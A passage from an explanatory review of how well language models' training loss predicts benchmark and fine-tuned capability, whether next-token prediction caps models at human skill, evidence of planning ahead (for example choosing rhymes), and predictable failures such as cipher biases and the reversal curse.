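Qin and colleagues studied what developers should do when they run out of new text. They trained some models on the same documents many times and others on a mixture of documents and paraphrases, which a small language model wrote in styles such as tables and lists of frequently asked questions. When they plotted benchmark results against validation loss, models from all these training strategies fell on one curve. This held for average accuracy on five benchmarks and for bits per byte on correct answers to harder tests of mathematics, facts and programming.

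They conclude that validation loss is a "sufficient statistic" for downstream capability, which would mean that knowing how a model was trained cannot improve a prediction of its capability from its loss. That claim is too strong for results on models of at most 600 million parameters, all trained on text derived from one corpus and compared mostly on averages. It is also in slight tension with the finding that removing duplicates shifts the curve. The paraphrases all came from documents in the same corpus, so perhaps they changed the data too little for a shift to show on a plot of averages.

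Loss predicts capabilities much less reliably when models have similar losses. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained eight models of 150 million parameters on the same 75 million tokens. They altered the training examples in different ways, such as by replacing some tokens at random or reversing the text.

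| Validation loss | Mean accuracy on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 3.792 | 42.9% |
| 3.824 | 42.1% |
| 3.826 | 42.5% |
| 3.870 | 43.3% |
| 3.884 | 41.2% |
| 3.909 | 41.2% |
| 3.910 | 42.5% |
| 4.000 | 41.0% |

The model with the highest loss was the least accurate, but the most accurate model had the fourth-lowest loss. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.6. Chen and colleagues consider benchmark scores at this size too noisy to rank the methods finely, so some of these reversals may be due to chance.

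### Why accuracy can jump or fall

A model's accuracy on a single task is harder to forecast than its average across tasks. Lourie and others (2025) found that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. On some of the rest, models make no visible progress until they reach a certain size, then improve abruptly. On others, larger models do worse (inverse scaling), though performance sometimes recovers as models grow further.

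The abrupt gains became known as emergent abilities after work by Wei and others in 2022. A year later Schaeffer and others asked whether these abilities were a "mirage", created by the way researchers score the answers. It's easy to see how scoring could have this effect. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long, that it counts only if every token is right, and that the model gets each token right with the same independent probability:

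| Probability of each correct token | Loss per answer token (nats) | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.357 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 0.223 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 0.105 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.051 | 59.9% |

The loss nearly halves between the first two rows while the score stays close to zero. It falls by only about 0.05 between the last two rows, yet the score rises by 25 percentage points. With credit for each correct token, the score would rise steadily throughout.

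Scoring doesn't seem to explain all of the irregularity. Lourie and colleagues write that carefully chosen metrics can reduce it but not eliminate it, citing Du and others (2024). Du and others related abilities to pretraining loss instead of model size, and tried to predict jumps from loss thresholds. On this view, a jump in accuracy can be real and still depend on the loss. But to predict the jump, a developer would have to know the threshold, which the loss formula doesn't include.

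A jump can matter to users even if the metric creates it. A program with one wrong token may not run, so someone who wants working code cares about the last column of the table. The middle column doesn't help someone who knows only the model's average loss on web text, because answers to one kind of question are a tiny part of that average.

A model's score on a multiple-choice test also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong answers, because it typically gets credit only if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than any of them. Suppose that a small model gives the correct ending of a story a probability of 1% and a tempting wrong ending 0.8%, while a larger model gives them 2% and 3%. The larger model's loss on the correct ending is 0.693 nats lower, but it chooses the wrong ending. If this happened on enough questions, the benchmark would show inverse scaling, with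 larger models scoring worse even though their loss on the correct answers kept improving.

In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) found a case in which loss and accuracy moved in opposite directions. The models trained repeatedly on a fixed pool of text, and Min tested them on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which they choose the most plausible continuation of a short description. The table compares three runs with the same number of training steps. The batch is the amount of text used for each step.

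| Training method | Validation loss | HellaSwag accuracy | Bits per byte, correct ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 512 sequences | 3.091 | 40.71% | 0.8980 |
| Batch of 1,024 sequences | 3.122 | 43.20% | 0.9042 |
| Batch of 1,024 sequences, DiLoCo | 3.128 | 45.81% | 0.9029 |

In DiLoCo, several groups of processors train separately for a set number of steps (32 here) before combining their updates. Across the three runs, accuracy is higher where validation loss is higher. But the run with the lowest validation loss is still the best when measured by bits per byte on the correct endings. A researcher who used only the loss on correct answers to check whether validation loss tracks capability would have missed the 5-point difference in accuracy.

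Min describes this as one of the few settings where loss and benchmarks consistently led to different conclusions, and calls DiLoCo promising but not yet conclusive. In the main batch-size experiments, accuracy was noisier than loss but generally supported the same choices.

### Choosing a model to fine-tune

Most users never see a base model, so developers care more about which base model will be best after fine-tuning. Pretraining loss predicts this less reliably.

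Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models with different amounts of weight decay and fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including mathematical and medical reasoning and responding safely to harmful requests. The clearest case of models with higher pretraining loss doing better after fine-tuning came from OLMo-2 models with one billion parameters and 140 training tokens per parameter. The model trained with the usual weight decay of 0.1 had the lowest pretraining loss, 2.6088. The models trained with weight decays of 0.3 and 1.0 had losses of 2.6208 and 2.7064, but both performed noticeably better on average after fine-tuning on the six reasoning datasets.

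The gap between 2.6088 and 2.7064 means the model that did better after fine-tuning had a perplexity about 10% higher beforehand. Han and colleagues suggest that stronger weight decay leaves a model easier to adapt. In their experiments, stronger decay generally made it easier for a linear probe to extract a text's sentiment and topic from the model's activations. Liu and colleagues' look-up table was an extreme example of a model that is hard to adapt.

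Lower pretraining loss still tended to go with better results after fine-tuning. Reversals occurred in three of the five groups of models, but each group had at most ten models, and no model had more than four billion parameters. Han and colleagues accept that for very large models with long training runs, a markedly lower loss may matter more than being easy to adapt.

The reversals are far more common in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* by Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025). They made 50 versions of a one-billion-parameter model by continuing its pretraining with different objectives, text mixtures and filtering methods. They then fine-tuned all 50 and checked, for each of the 1,225 possible pairs, whether an indicator available before fine-tuning would have correctly predicted the better model.

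| Indicator | Common sense | Answering with retrieved documents | Answering from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on hidden spans of text | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Accuracy on retrieval tasks, given five examples | 70% | 77% | 70% |

When two models were compared, the one with higher next-token perplexity did better after fine-tuning about two-thirds of the time, so choosing the model with lower perplexity was worse than choosing at random. A likely reason is that several training objectives taught models to fill in missing spans, which could make them worse at predicting the next token but better after fine-tuning.

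These results are consistent with the perplexity-capability correspondence, which applies only when the data are fixed, because Zeng and colleagues varied both the data and the objective. They also held model size constant, and they note that perplexity predicts fine-tuned performance well when the models differ in size. But perplexity would have been misleading for a team choosing between objectives or data mixtures, which is the situation they studied. Even a classifier that combined five indicators got about a quarter of the pairs wrong.

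*EvoLM* (Qi, Nie et al., 2025) reports correlations close to zero between perplexity and accuracy on reasoning tasks. The study measured the perplexity of fine-tuned models, so this result tells us little about pretraining loss. Fine-tuning changes the probabilities a model gives to ordinary text, and this may not correspond to any change in its ability to solve problems. Scores from a separate model that graded the answers correlated better with accuracy, at roughly 0.62 to 0.84 on most tasks.

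Qi and colleagues also compared a model trained on 40 billion tokens from start to finish with a checkpoint taken after 40 billion tokens of a longer run. The checkpoint had not yet undergone the gradual reduction in learning rate that normally ends training. The two had almost the same average accuracy on general benchmarks, 49.4% and 49.1%, but performed very differently after the same fine-tuning. Given sixteen attempts at each of the easiest problems from a mathematics benchmark, the fully trained model solved 18.0% of them at least once, and the checkpoint solved only 9.4%.

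The text used in pretraining can have an even larger effect. When Qi and colleagues added 50 billion tokens of mathematical text before fine-tuning, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 6.0% to 19.3%. The same kind of extra training gradually lowered the base model's scores on general benchmarks, so anyone who judged the models by those scores would have rejected it.

### Training for too long

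Small models are cheap to run, so developers often train them on far more text than would give the lowest loss for the same compute, according to a scaling law. More pretraining normally keeps lowering the loss, but it can stop improving how well the model performs after fine-tuning.

Qi and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models on 20 to 320 billion tokens. Average accuracy on general benchmarks rose from 46.4% at 20 billion tokens to 51.9% at 80 billion, but only to 52.5% at 320 billion. They also gave each model further mathematical pretraining and fine-tuning, had it answer each mathematics problem sixteen times, and took the most common answer. Accuracy rose from 8% at 20 billion tokens to 15% at 80 billion, but only to 17% at 320 billion. On other kinds of reasoning, such as logic puzzles and questions about code, some scores fell after 160 billion tokens.

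Springer and others (2025) describe a more serious problem, which they call catastrophic overtraining. As Qi and colleagues summarise it, too much pretraining makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights, so fine-tuning causes more forgetting and the final model is worse. But that work relied on intermediate checkpoints, which may do badly only because their learning rate had not yet come down. Qi and colleagues completed every run and found a plateau, with modest declines on some tasks. The evidence for a plateau is therefore stronger than the evidence for catastrophic overtraining, at least for models of about this size.

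### Forecasting a score and forecasting a skill

Many models can fall on a single curve even though loss often ranks similar models wrongly, because the two comparisons cover very different ranges of loss. Qin and colleagues' fitted formula gives a loss of about 6.8 for a model with 14 million parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter, and 2.7 for one with 600 million parameters and the same ratio. Across a range of four nats, scores on almost any benchmark that these models can do at all will track the loss. The models in the weight-decay reversal were less than 0.1 nats apart, so they would almost overlap on a plot covering that range.

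Loss therefore forecasts capabilities best when the models are trained on the same data with the same objective, differ widely in scale, and are scored on an average of several benchmarks before any fine-tuning. Each departure from these conditions weakens the forecast, and a new data mixture requires a new curve relating loss to benchmark scores. If a decision depends on a difference of a few hundredths of a nat, or on performance after fine-tuning, it is safer to fine-tune the candidates and test them, as Singhal and colleagues did at NVIDIA.

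All of these forecasts also depend on a benchmark chosen in advance. To predict how well a larger model will fix bugs, researchers need bug-fixing results from enough smaller models to draw a curve. If the smaller models all score at chance, researchers can still measure the loss on correct fixes, which may fall smoothly, but they won't know how low it must get before a model starts to produce working fixes. If nobody has thought to test a skill, researchers have no results to extrapolate from.

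Lourie and colleagues make a similar distinction when they write that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities, even when those capabilities are hard to know in advance. If a new architecture reaches the same loss as an existing model on the same data, the existing model gives a fair idea of what the new one can do. No such model exists for a loss that nobody has reached. A scaling law can predict that loss to within several per cent, but it has no term for arithmetic, programming or any other skill.

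## Does the objective limit models to human skill or one-word foresight?

Training a model to predict the next token of human writing doesn't necessarily limit it to the abilities of the people who wrote the text, or to looking only one token ahead. People often infer these limits from the training objective, rather than extrapolating from a loss. However, the evidence of how far models get past either limit is fairly modest.

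### Why predicting can be harder than writing

The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, attacks the idea of a human ceiling. His argument about GPTs, OpenAI's family of language models, has roughly four steps:

1. The loss depends on the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next. A different token that would have been just as plausible earns no credit.
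2. The actual token depended on whatever produced the text, including calculations, experiments and events that the writer merely reported.
3. Working out that token from the preceding text can take more ability than the writer needed to produce it.
4. A model that matched the best human writer could therefore still lower its loss by improving, so the objective doesn't stop rewarding improvement at the human level.

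Most of the post gives cases that support step 3. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its primes, as in "8633, 89, 97". The page's author picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them. A model reads from left to right, so it has to factor 8633 to predict the 89. A computer can easily multiply two 300-digit primes, but nobody has published a practical way to factor the product.

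The same is true of hashes. A hash function turns a text into a scrambled code that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. If a page lists each hash before its text, a predictor would have to reverse the function to predict the text, while the author only had to compute it. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce samples that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Such a network could make up a text, hash it, and print the hash first, so it would never have to recover a text from its hash.

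Scientists write the results section of a paper after running the experiment, and reporters write a news story after the events it covers. A model that has not read about the outcome elsewhere would have to predict it. Many texts also took hours or days to draft, while a model has to predict each token in a single pass through a fixed number of layers.

Models are also trained to predict human errors, such as a pupil writing "7 × 8 = 54". To give 54 a high probability, a model needs some grasp of how this pupil goes wrong. A model that was merely bad at arithmetic would usually make different mistakes. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to play that person's mistakes on stage without being equally prone to them.

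### An incentive is not an achievement

Commenters on the post mostly accepted that training on prediction doesn't limit models to human skill, but several objected to Yudkowsky's reasoning and conclusion. He ends by saying that GPTs are predictors, not imitators or simulators. One commenter pointed out that this is a claim about trained networks, while his examples are about the training task.

Yudkowsky also writes that the training task is harder than being a human. Commenters replied that the comparison depends on how well one has to do each task. Predicting the signals from your own retina well enough to live an ordinary life is easier than predicting web text almost perfectly, but no one could predict those signals almost perfectly. Being human also has no maximum score, and more intelligent people do better at many parts of it.

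Another objection is that we can infer little from the minimum of a loss function about the loss that a particular system will reach. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that he only meant that the objective keeps rewarding improvement past the human level, and he appears to have confirmed this. That claim is correct, and it's enough to refute the ceiling argument. But it is weak, since it holds for practically any task, including playing chess and calculating digits of pi, as one defender noted. We can't infer from it what any network will learn.

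The list of primes shows how far a model can fall short of what the loss rewards. Each product determines its two primes, so apart from their order they add nothing to the entropy floor. The ideal minimiser of the loss would factor every product instantly, because the floor doesn't depend on how much computation a prediction needs. A real network has a fixed number of layers, which limits its computation per prediction, and Yudkowsky concedes that GPTs obviously won't succeed with primes of any significant size.

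Even if a network could represent a method for factoring, training might never find it. Suppose that a model knows only that the next number is a 300-digit prime. There are about $1.3\times10^{297}$ of those, so its loss on that number is about 684 nats, nearly all of which it could save by factoring. If one such list entry appears per trillion tokens, the average saving is

$$\frac{684}{10^{12}}\approx 7\times10^{-10}\text{ nats per token}.$$

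An improvement of 0.001 nats on one token in a thousand would save $10^{-6}$ nats per token on average, more than a thousand times as much as learning to factor. A network with limited capacity therefore lowers its loss further by learning the common pattern. Factoring is also hard to learn because a half-working method is hardly better than none, which leaves gradient descent almost no small improvements to follow.

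Rarity matters less when a skill helps with many kinds of text and even partial mastery lowers the loss. Arithmetic is an example, because a rough sense of a sum's size rules out most answers. Michaud and others proposed in 2023 that models learn progressively rarer skills as they get larger and train for longer. On that view, the objective rewards some superhuman abilities strongly enough to produce them and others too weakly to have any effect, but we can't tell from Yudkowsky's argument which abilities fall into which group.

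### People against small models

Language models became better than people at next-token prediction years ago. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess each next token in passages of web text, showing them the right answer after every guess. Over 18,530 guesses, participants were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same text, and a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant.

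Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%. Unfamiliarity with tokens explains part of the gap between people and models. People came considerably closer to the models when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole-word tokens, but the researchers note that this filter also removes many rare names, which models predict better than people do.

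Accuracy measures only the top guess, so the researchers also estimated human perplexity. People can't write down a probability for each of some 50,000 tokens, so the researchers showed them two candidates, the real token and one generated by a small model, and asked how likely each was to be real. They used these ratings to estimate the probability that people give to the real token. People did worse than fairly small models such as GPT-2-large on this measure too. The estimate is rough because it relies on 120 passages and on the assumption that everyone has the same probabilities in mind.

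The smallest models in these comparisons already predicted the next token better than people, though they were poor at writing, worse at programming, and far below people at nearly everything else. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* raises the possibility that much of their advantage came from knowing how often particular names and phrases occur. It adds that a model could predict better than people and still be bad at planning. So models can exceed human-level prediction, but doing so doesn't make them better than people at anything else.

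### Playing better than the players in the data

A more direct test is whether a model can outperform the people who produced its training data at what they were trying to do. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They used about a billion games from the website Lichess to train networks of 50 million parameters to predict the moves as text. Three networks were trained only on games between players rated at most 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. The networks' input did not include the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

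Each network then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, 100 at each of three strengths. A network lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature close to zero, where a network nearly always plays the move it gives the highest probability, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of roughly 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

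Temperature matters because of how the loss treats a mixture of players. Suppose that $k$ players with move probabilities $f_1,\dots,f_k$ contribute equally to the data in every position. The lowest loss belongs to a model $\hat f$ that averages them, and its expected score $R$ is then the average of theirs:

$$\hat f(y\mid x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}f_i(y\mid x),\qquad R(\hat f)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\le\max_i R(f_i).$$

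In this setting, therefore, an ideal predictor that samples moves from its own probabilities provably can't beat the best human player.

Lowering the temperature lets a model outperform the players it imitates because it works like a majority vote. Suppose two players face positions with ten legal moves, one of them best. One player always finds the best move in openings and moves at random in endgames, and the other does the reverse. If openings and endgames are equally common, each player finds the best move 55% of the time. A model that averages the two players gives the best move a probability of 55% in every position and each of the others 5%. At normal temperature it's no better than either player, but if it always picks the most likely move, it plays perfectly.

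The same thing happens with a single player who knows the best move but often slips, as long as the mistakes are spread across different moves. If most players make the same mistake, the majority vote is always that mistake. A low temperature therefore removes errors that differ between players and makes shared errors more frequent.

Zhang and colleagues looked at how the 1000 network's moves improved, using Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning against its weakest level:

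| Temperature | Chance of winning | Chose Stockfish's top move | Chose one of its top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 54.3% |

The average gain in the chance of winning is only about two percentage points, but it comes mostly from a small share of positions where the gain is much larger. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder. The three rows are for one network with one loss, so the loss can't reflect the difference in playing strength.

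The explanation for the 1500 network's failure is less certain. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of the 1500 dataset than in those of the weaker ones, so a vote would have fewer scattered errors to remove. But they could measure variety only in positions that many games shared, which leaves out most of the middle game. They also didn't train networks on players of equal strength but different variety, which would have been a better test. In a toy classification problem where they did control variety, more variety helped.

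They claim only that low temperature removes errors, and they present no evidence that it leads to new abstract reasoning or to solutions that a human expert couldn't devise. A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), trained models on text from simulated experts with different knowledge and distinguished skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. Generalization matters most for whether models can exceed human skill, because a model that only removes errors or picks the right expert still needs someone in the data to know the answer.

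Whether a system's skill is evidence about prediction depends on how the system was trained. AlphaZero far surpassed earlier champion chess engines, but it learned by reinforcement learning on games against itself, so its strength doesn't show what a model can learn by predicting the moves of weak players. The strongest current language models also go through extensive reinforcement learning after next-token training. When one of them solves a problem that experts had failed to solve, this doesn't by itself show what prediction alone can produce. In 2024, one commenter on Yudkowsky's post called the question academic because developers no longer relied on human text alone.

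### How a later token shapes an earlier computation

Next-token prediction can train a Transformer to compute information that is useful beyond the next word. In the sentence "The capital of France, of course, is Paris", the network's immediate task at "France" is to predict a comma. But later positions can read the activations it computes there, through a mechanism called attention. When the network reaches "is", it can use what it stored at "France" to predict "Paris".

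Gradients travel the same route in reverse. If "Paris" got too low a probability, the computer works out how every earlier activation contributed to that error, including those at "France", and adjusts the weights that produced them. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss on the prediction made at position $j$, and $\theta_i$ the copy of the weights in use at position $i$. All copies are equal, so the full gradient adds up their separate contributions:

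$$\nabla_\theta\ell=\underbrace{\sum_i\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i}_{\text{own prediction}}+\underbrace{\sum_i\sum_{j>i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j}_{\text{later predictions}}$$

Each term of the loss concerns a single next token, but the second sum rewards computations at one position that improve predictions at later positions. Training can therefore teach a network to prepare for tokens far ahead.

A network may still do little computation specifically for later tokens. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways an activation can be useful later. In pre-caching, the network computes something because later positions will need it, even though it doesn't help the current prediction and makes that prediction somewhat worse. With breadcrumbs, the network computes what it needs for the current prediction, and the result happens to be useful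 at later positions too.

To tell the two explanations apart, they trained networks with the second sum removed, which they call myopic training. A myopic network can still read its earlier activations, but training doesn't optimize those activations to be useful at later positions. If a myopic network does almost as well as an ordinary one, breadcrumbs are nearly enough to explain the ordinary network's performance.

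The first experiment used a task that requires preparation. The network reads a series of random numbers and usually has to repeat the current one. Occasionally it must return a sum of sines calculated from the previous ten numbers, which is too much for a small network to do at once. An ordinary two-layer network learned to calculate and store each sine as its number arrived. It did so even when only 1% of positions asked for the sum, so that about 90% of the stored sines were never used. The myopic network had a loss of 1.10, compared with 0.096 for the ordinary one and 1.26 for a network that always answers zero.

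Ordinary text gave a very different result. Wu and colleagues trained networks of GPT-2's smallest size, 124 million parameters, on passages of 64 tokens:

| Training | Loss on new text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowered the loss by 2.05, and the myopic network achieved 1.93 of that reduction, or 94%. To estimate how much the ordinary network gave up by preparing for later tokens, the researchers trained a new network to optimize only its current prediction while reading the ordinary network's stored activations. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary network's. So a network of this size sacrifices very little on its current prediction to help with later ones.

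Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, of up to 2.8 billion parameters. But those models had ordinary pretraining before their myopic training began, so some of the larger gap may reflect the difficulty of unlearning what they already did.

### Preparation without planning

Very small models can also depend heavily on pre-caching. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained tiny networks on simple children's stories and got a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. That gap is six times the one in GPT-2, though the text and the networks were too different for a close comparison. The myopic networks learned parts of speech and sentence structure about as well as the ordinary ones, so weaker basic grammar doesn't explain their higher loss.

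Much of what the myopic networks lacked may have been mundane pre-caching that few people would call planning. Suppose a story introduces Elena Marsh and later mentions "Elena" again. A common mechanism for predicting "Marsh" after the second "Elena" has two steps. At the first "Marsh", the network stores the fact that the previous token was "Elena". At the second "Elena", it finds the position where that fact is stored and copies the token from that position. The stored fact contributes little to predicting what follows the first "Marsh", so myopic training does little to encourage storing it.

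Rofin and colleagues add another explanation for features that seem to look ahead. A network uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful at some positions tends to happen at others too. They traced this in a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Predicting the next move gave the network no detectable training signal to represent squares that had no bearing on that move. The network still learned to represent them, though less reliably, from predicting later moves and from sharing weights across positions.

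They also trained a linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2, an open Google model with two billion parameters, to predict tokens several positions ahead. The probe relied mostly on features that affected the immediate next token, which they take as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. Being able to read a future word from a model's activations therefore doesn't show that the model was preparing to write it.

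### Choosing the rhyme first

Showing that a model plans requires changing the supposed plan and checking whether the text changes to match. In 2025 Lindsey and others at Anthropic did this with the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found internal features for "rabbit" and another candidate, "habit", at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

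When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model often ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 poems, whether or not the word rhymed, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. Injecting the features at other positions had no effect. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method may have missed some.

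Claude 3.5 Haiku has been fine-tuned, and outsiders can't inspect it, so Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tried a simpler version of the experiment on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including base models. They averaged a model's activations over lines ending in one rhyme, did the same for a second rhyme, and added the difference to the activations at the end of a new line. In nearly all the models, the next line then ended in the second rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed.

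That alone wouldn't prove planning, because the intervention might only have changed the earlier sound the model matched when it reached the last word. So Maar and colleagues gave the model only the second line of each couplet, without its last word, and had it fill in that word again. For a line such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", the input no longer included "brick" from the line before. The model still picked a word with the right rhyme more often than chance, which means the earlier words in the line had been leading up to that rhyme. Lines written under the intervention led up to the new rhyme in the same way.

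The same researchers found shorter-range foresight in answers to questions. When they shifted a model's activations from an answer such as "eye" towards "heart", it wrote "an" less often and "a" more often before the noun.

Maar and colleagues somewhat overstate how common implicit planning is when they call it universal. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count something as a plan only if it causes a particular later word and shapes the words before it. They found that the ability to plan in this sense grew with size in Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Models with this ability could represent "accountant" in advance and write "an" because of it. In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

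Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a similar gap between the information models encode and the information they use. In three families of open models, they could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, and more easily in larger models. But when they replaced those activations with ones from another couplet, only the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 changed its rhyme. The others kept attending to the original rhyming word while generating the line. Maar and colleagues also found that interventions at the line break worked in both the base and fine-tuned versions of this Gemma model, so the effect does not require fine-tuning.

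This kind of planning doesn't have to make the current prediction worse. People who write couplets often choose the rhyme first and build the line around it, so a good guess at the rhyme also helps predict the words before it. A network could learn to make that guess even if each position were trained only to predict its own next token. This may explain why there is strong evidence of planning in poems even though Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 made its current predictions almost no worse to prepare for later tokens.

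How far ahead a model prepares also depends on what it learned to predict. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compared models trained on strings from an artificial grammar with models trained to write out paths through a graph. In the grammar models, the activations before each output mostly carried information about the next few tokens. In the path-finding models, they carried much more information about later steps, even with ordinary next-token training. A correct path depends on where it has to end, whereas tokens in the grammar depended mostly on nearby tokens.

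Fine-tuning generally strengthened the effects that Maar and colleagues measured, so tests on a fine-tuned assistant may overstate how much planning the model learned from next-token prediction. Evidence that a model steers towards a rhyme or a noun also doesn't show that it pursues a goal across a conversation, which would require a different kind of evidence.

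## Failures that the objective does predict

The training objective is a better guide to the kinds of mistake a model will make than to the upper limits of its skill or foresight. Researchers have used it to explain why models decode some ciphers much better than others, can't recall a fact when a question reverses its order, and confidently give false birthdays. They predicted some of these failures before observing them, and traced others to the objective afterwards.

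### Improbable answers and rare tasks

*Embers of Autoregression* uses a method from cognitive science: identifying the problem a system developed to solve, then using it to predict what the system should be good and bad at. For example, Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds a year, has a better spatial memory than the scrub jay, which depends much less on stored seeds. Language models are mainly trained to predict the next word of web text, so the researchers expected them to do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant.

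Decoding a cipher is such a task. Let $x$ be the coded message and $y$ a possible solution. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(y\mid x)\;\propto\;P(x\mid y)\,P(y).$$

The first factor measures how well the solution fits the code, and the second measures how common the solution is as text. The second factor can affect the answer to a simple cipher, even though only one solution fits, because a network learns the first factor imperfectly and leaves some probability on wrong solutions. If the right word fits the code ten times better than a wrong one, but the wrong word is a thousand times more common in that position, the wrong word ends up a hundred times more probable. The researchers claim only that a network's errors should look as if it calculated these two factors separately, not that it actually does.

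When asked to decode sentences in which one word was unlikely, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both wrote the likelier word more often than the correct one. For example, GPT-4 decoded "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" with "own" in place of "owl".

The researchers also expected models to do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of the same complexity, because the training text contains fewer examples of them. GPT-4's results supported both predictions:

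| Task | Common task or likely answer | Rare task or unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | Ordinary sentence: 51% | Scrambled sentence: 13% |
| Restoring the order of reversed words | Ordinary sentence: 97% | Scrambled sentence: 53% |
| Decoding other shift ciphers | Shift of one letter: 82% | Shift of two letters: 2% |
| Forming acronyms | From first letters: 76% | From second letters: 3% |
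| Sorting words | Alphabetical: 80% | Reverse alphabetical: 32% |

Difficulty doesn't easily explain the cipher results, since GPT-4 also scored 76% with a shift of three. Shifts of one, three and thirteen are the most common online, and GPT-4 scored below 3% on every other shift. Sorting numbers is a useful check because web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 did about equally well at both (82% and 80%).

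Counting followed the same pattern. GPT-4 correctly counted a string of 30 letters but also answered 30 for a string of 29, a number that is much less common in text than 30. In lists of up to 100 words, its accuracy correlated more closely with how often the correct number appears on the web (0.84) than with the number's size (0.70).

Rot-13 also allows an unusually clean comparison between encoding and decoding, which are the same operation because shifting a letter thirteen places twice returns the original letter. GPT-4 got 51% of ordinary sentences right when decoding but 21% when encoding, where the correct output looks like gibberish. The probability of the input had a much less consistent effect, as the researchers had predicted.

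These models had already been fine-tuned, so the effects of next-token training evidently persisted after fine-tuning. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested whether these effects also persist in a model trained to reason. They repeated some of the tests on a preview version of OpenAI's o1, which learned through reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. The model did much better overall than the earlier ones, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

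On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on common and rare tasks, perhaps because both had become too easy. When McCoy and colleagues made sorting harder by using only words that start with "i", o1 did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. Its accuracy was nearly the same when forming acronyms from the first letters of words (100%) as from the second letters (99.9%), but it used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters.

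The o1 preview dates from September 2024, so its scores may be a poor guide to the size of the effect in current models. A small test in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows how much written reasoning can help. Asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the open model DeepSeek-V3 always answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and correctly answered 1. The test doesn't show whether R1 still does better when the right answer is a common one.

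### Facts learned in one direction

A model that has learned "A is B" may be unable to complete "B is". In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first in 30 of the facts, and the description always came first in another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings.

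| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the researchers gave the models a description, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the dataset. Larger models, more data and extra training facts stated in both orders didn't help.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When they asked for the child of a parent it had named, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. It correctly named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but couldn't name her son. This evidence is weaker because outsiders can't check GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals. However,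 base models from Meta's Llama family showed the same asymmetry.

The loss offers a partial explanation. After the model has read A, training on "A is B" lowers

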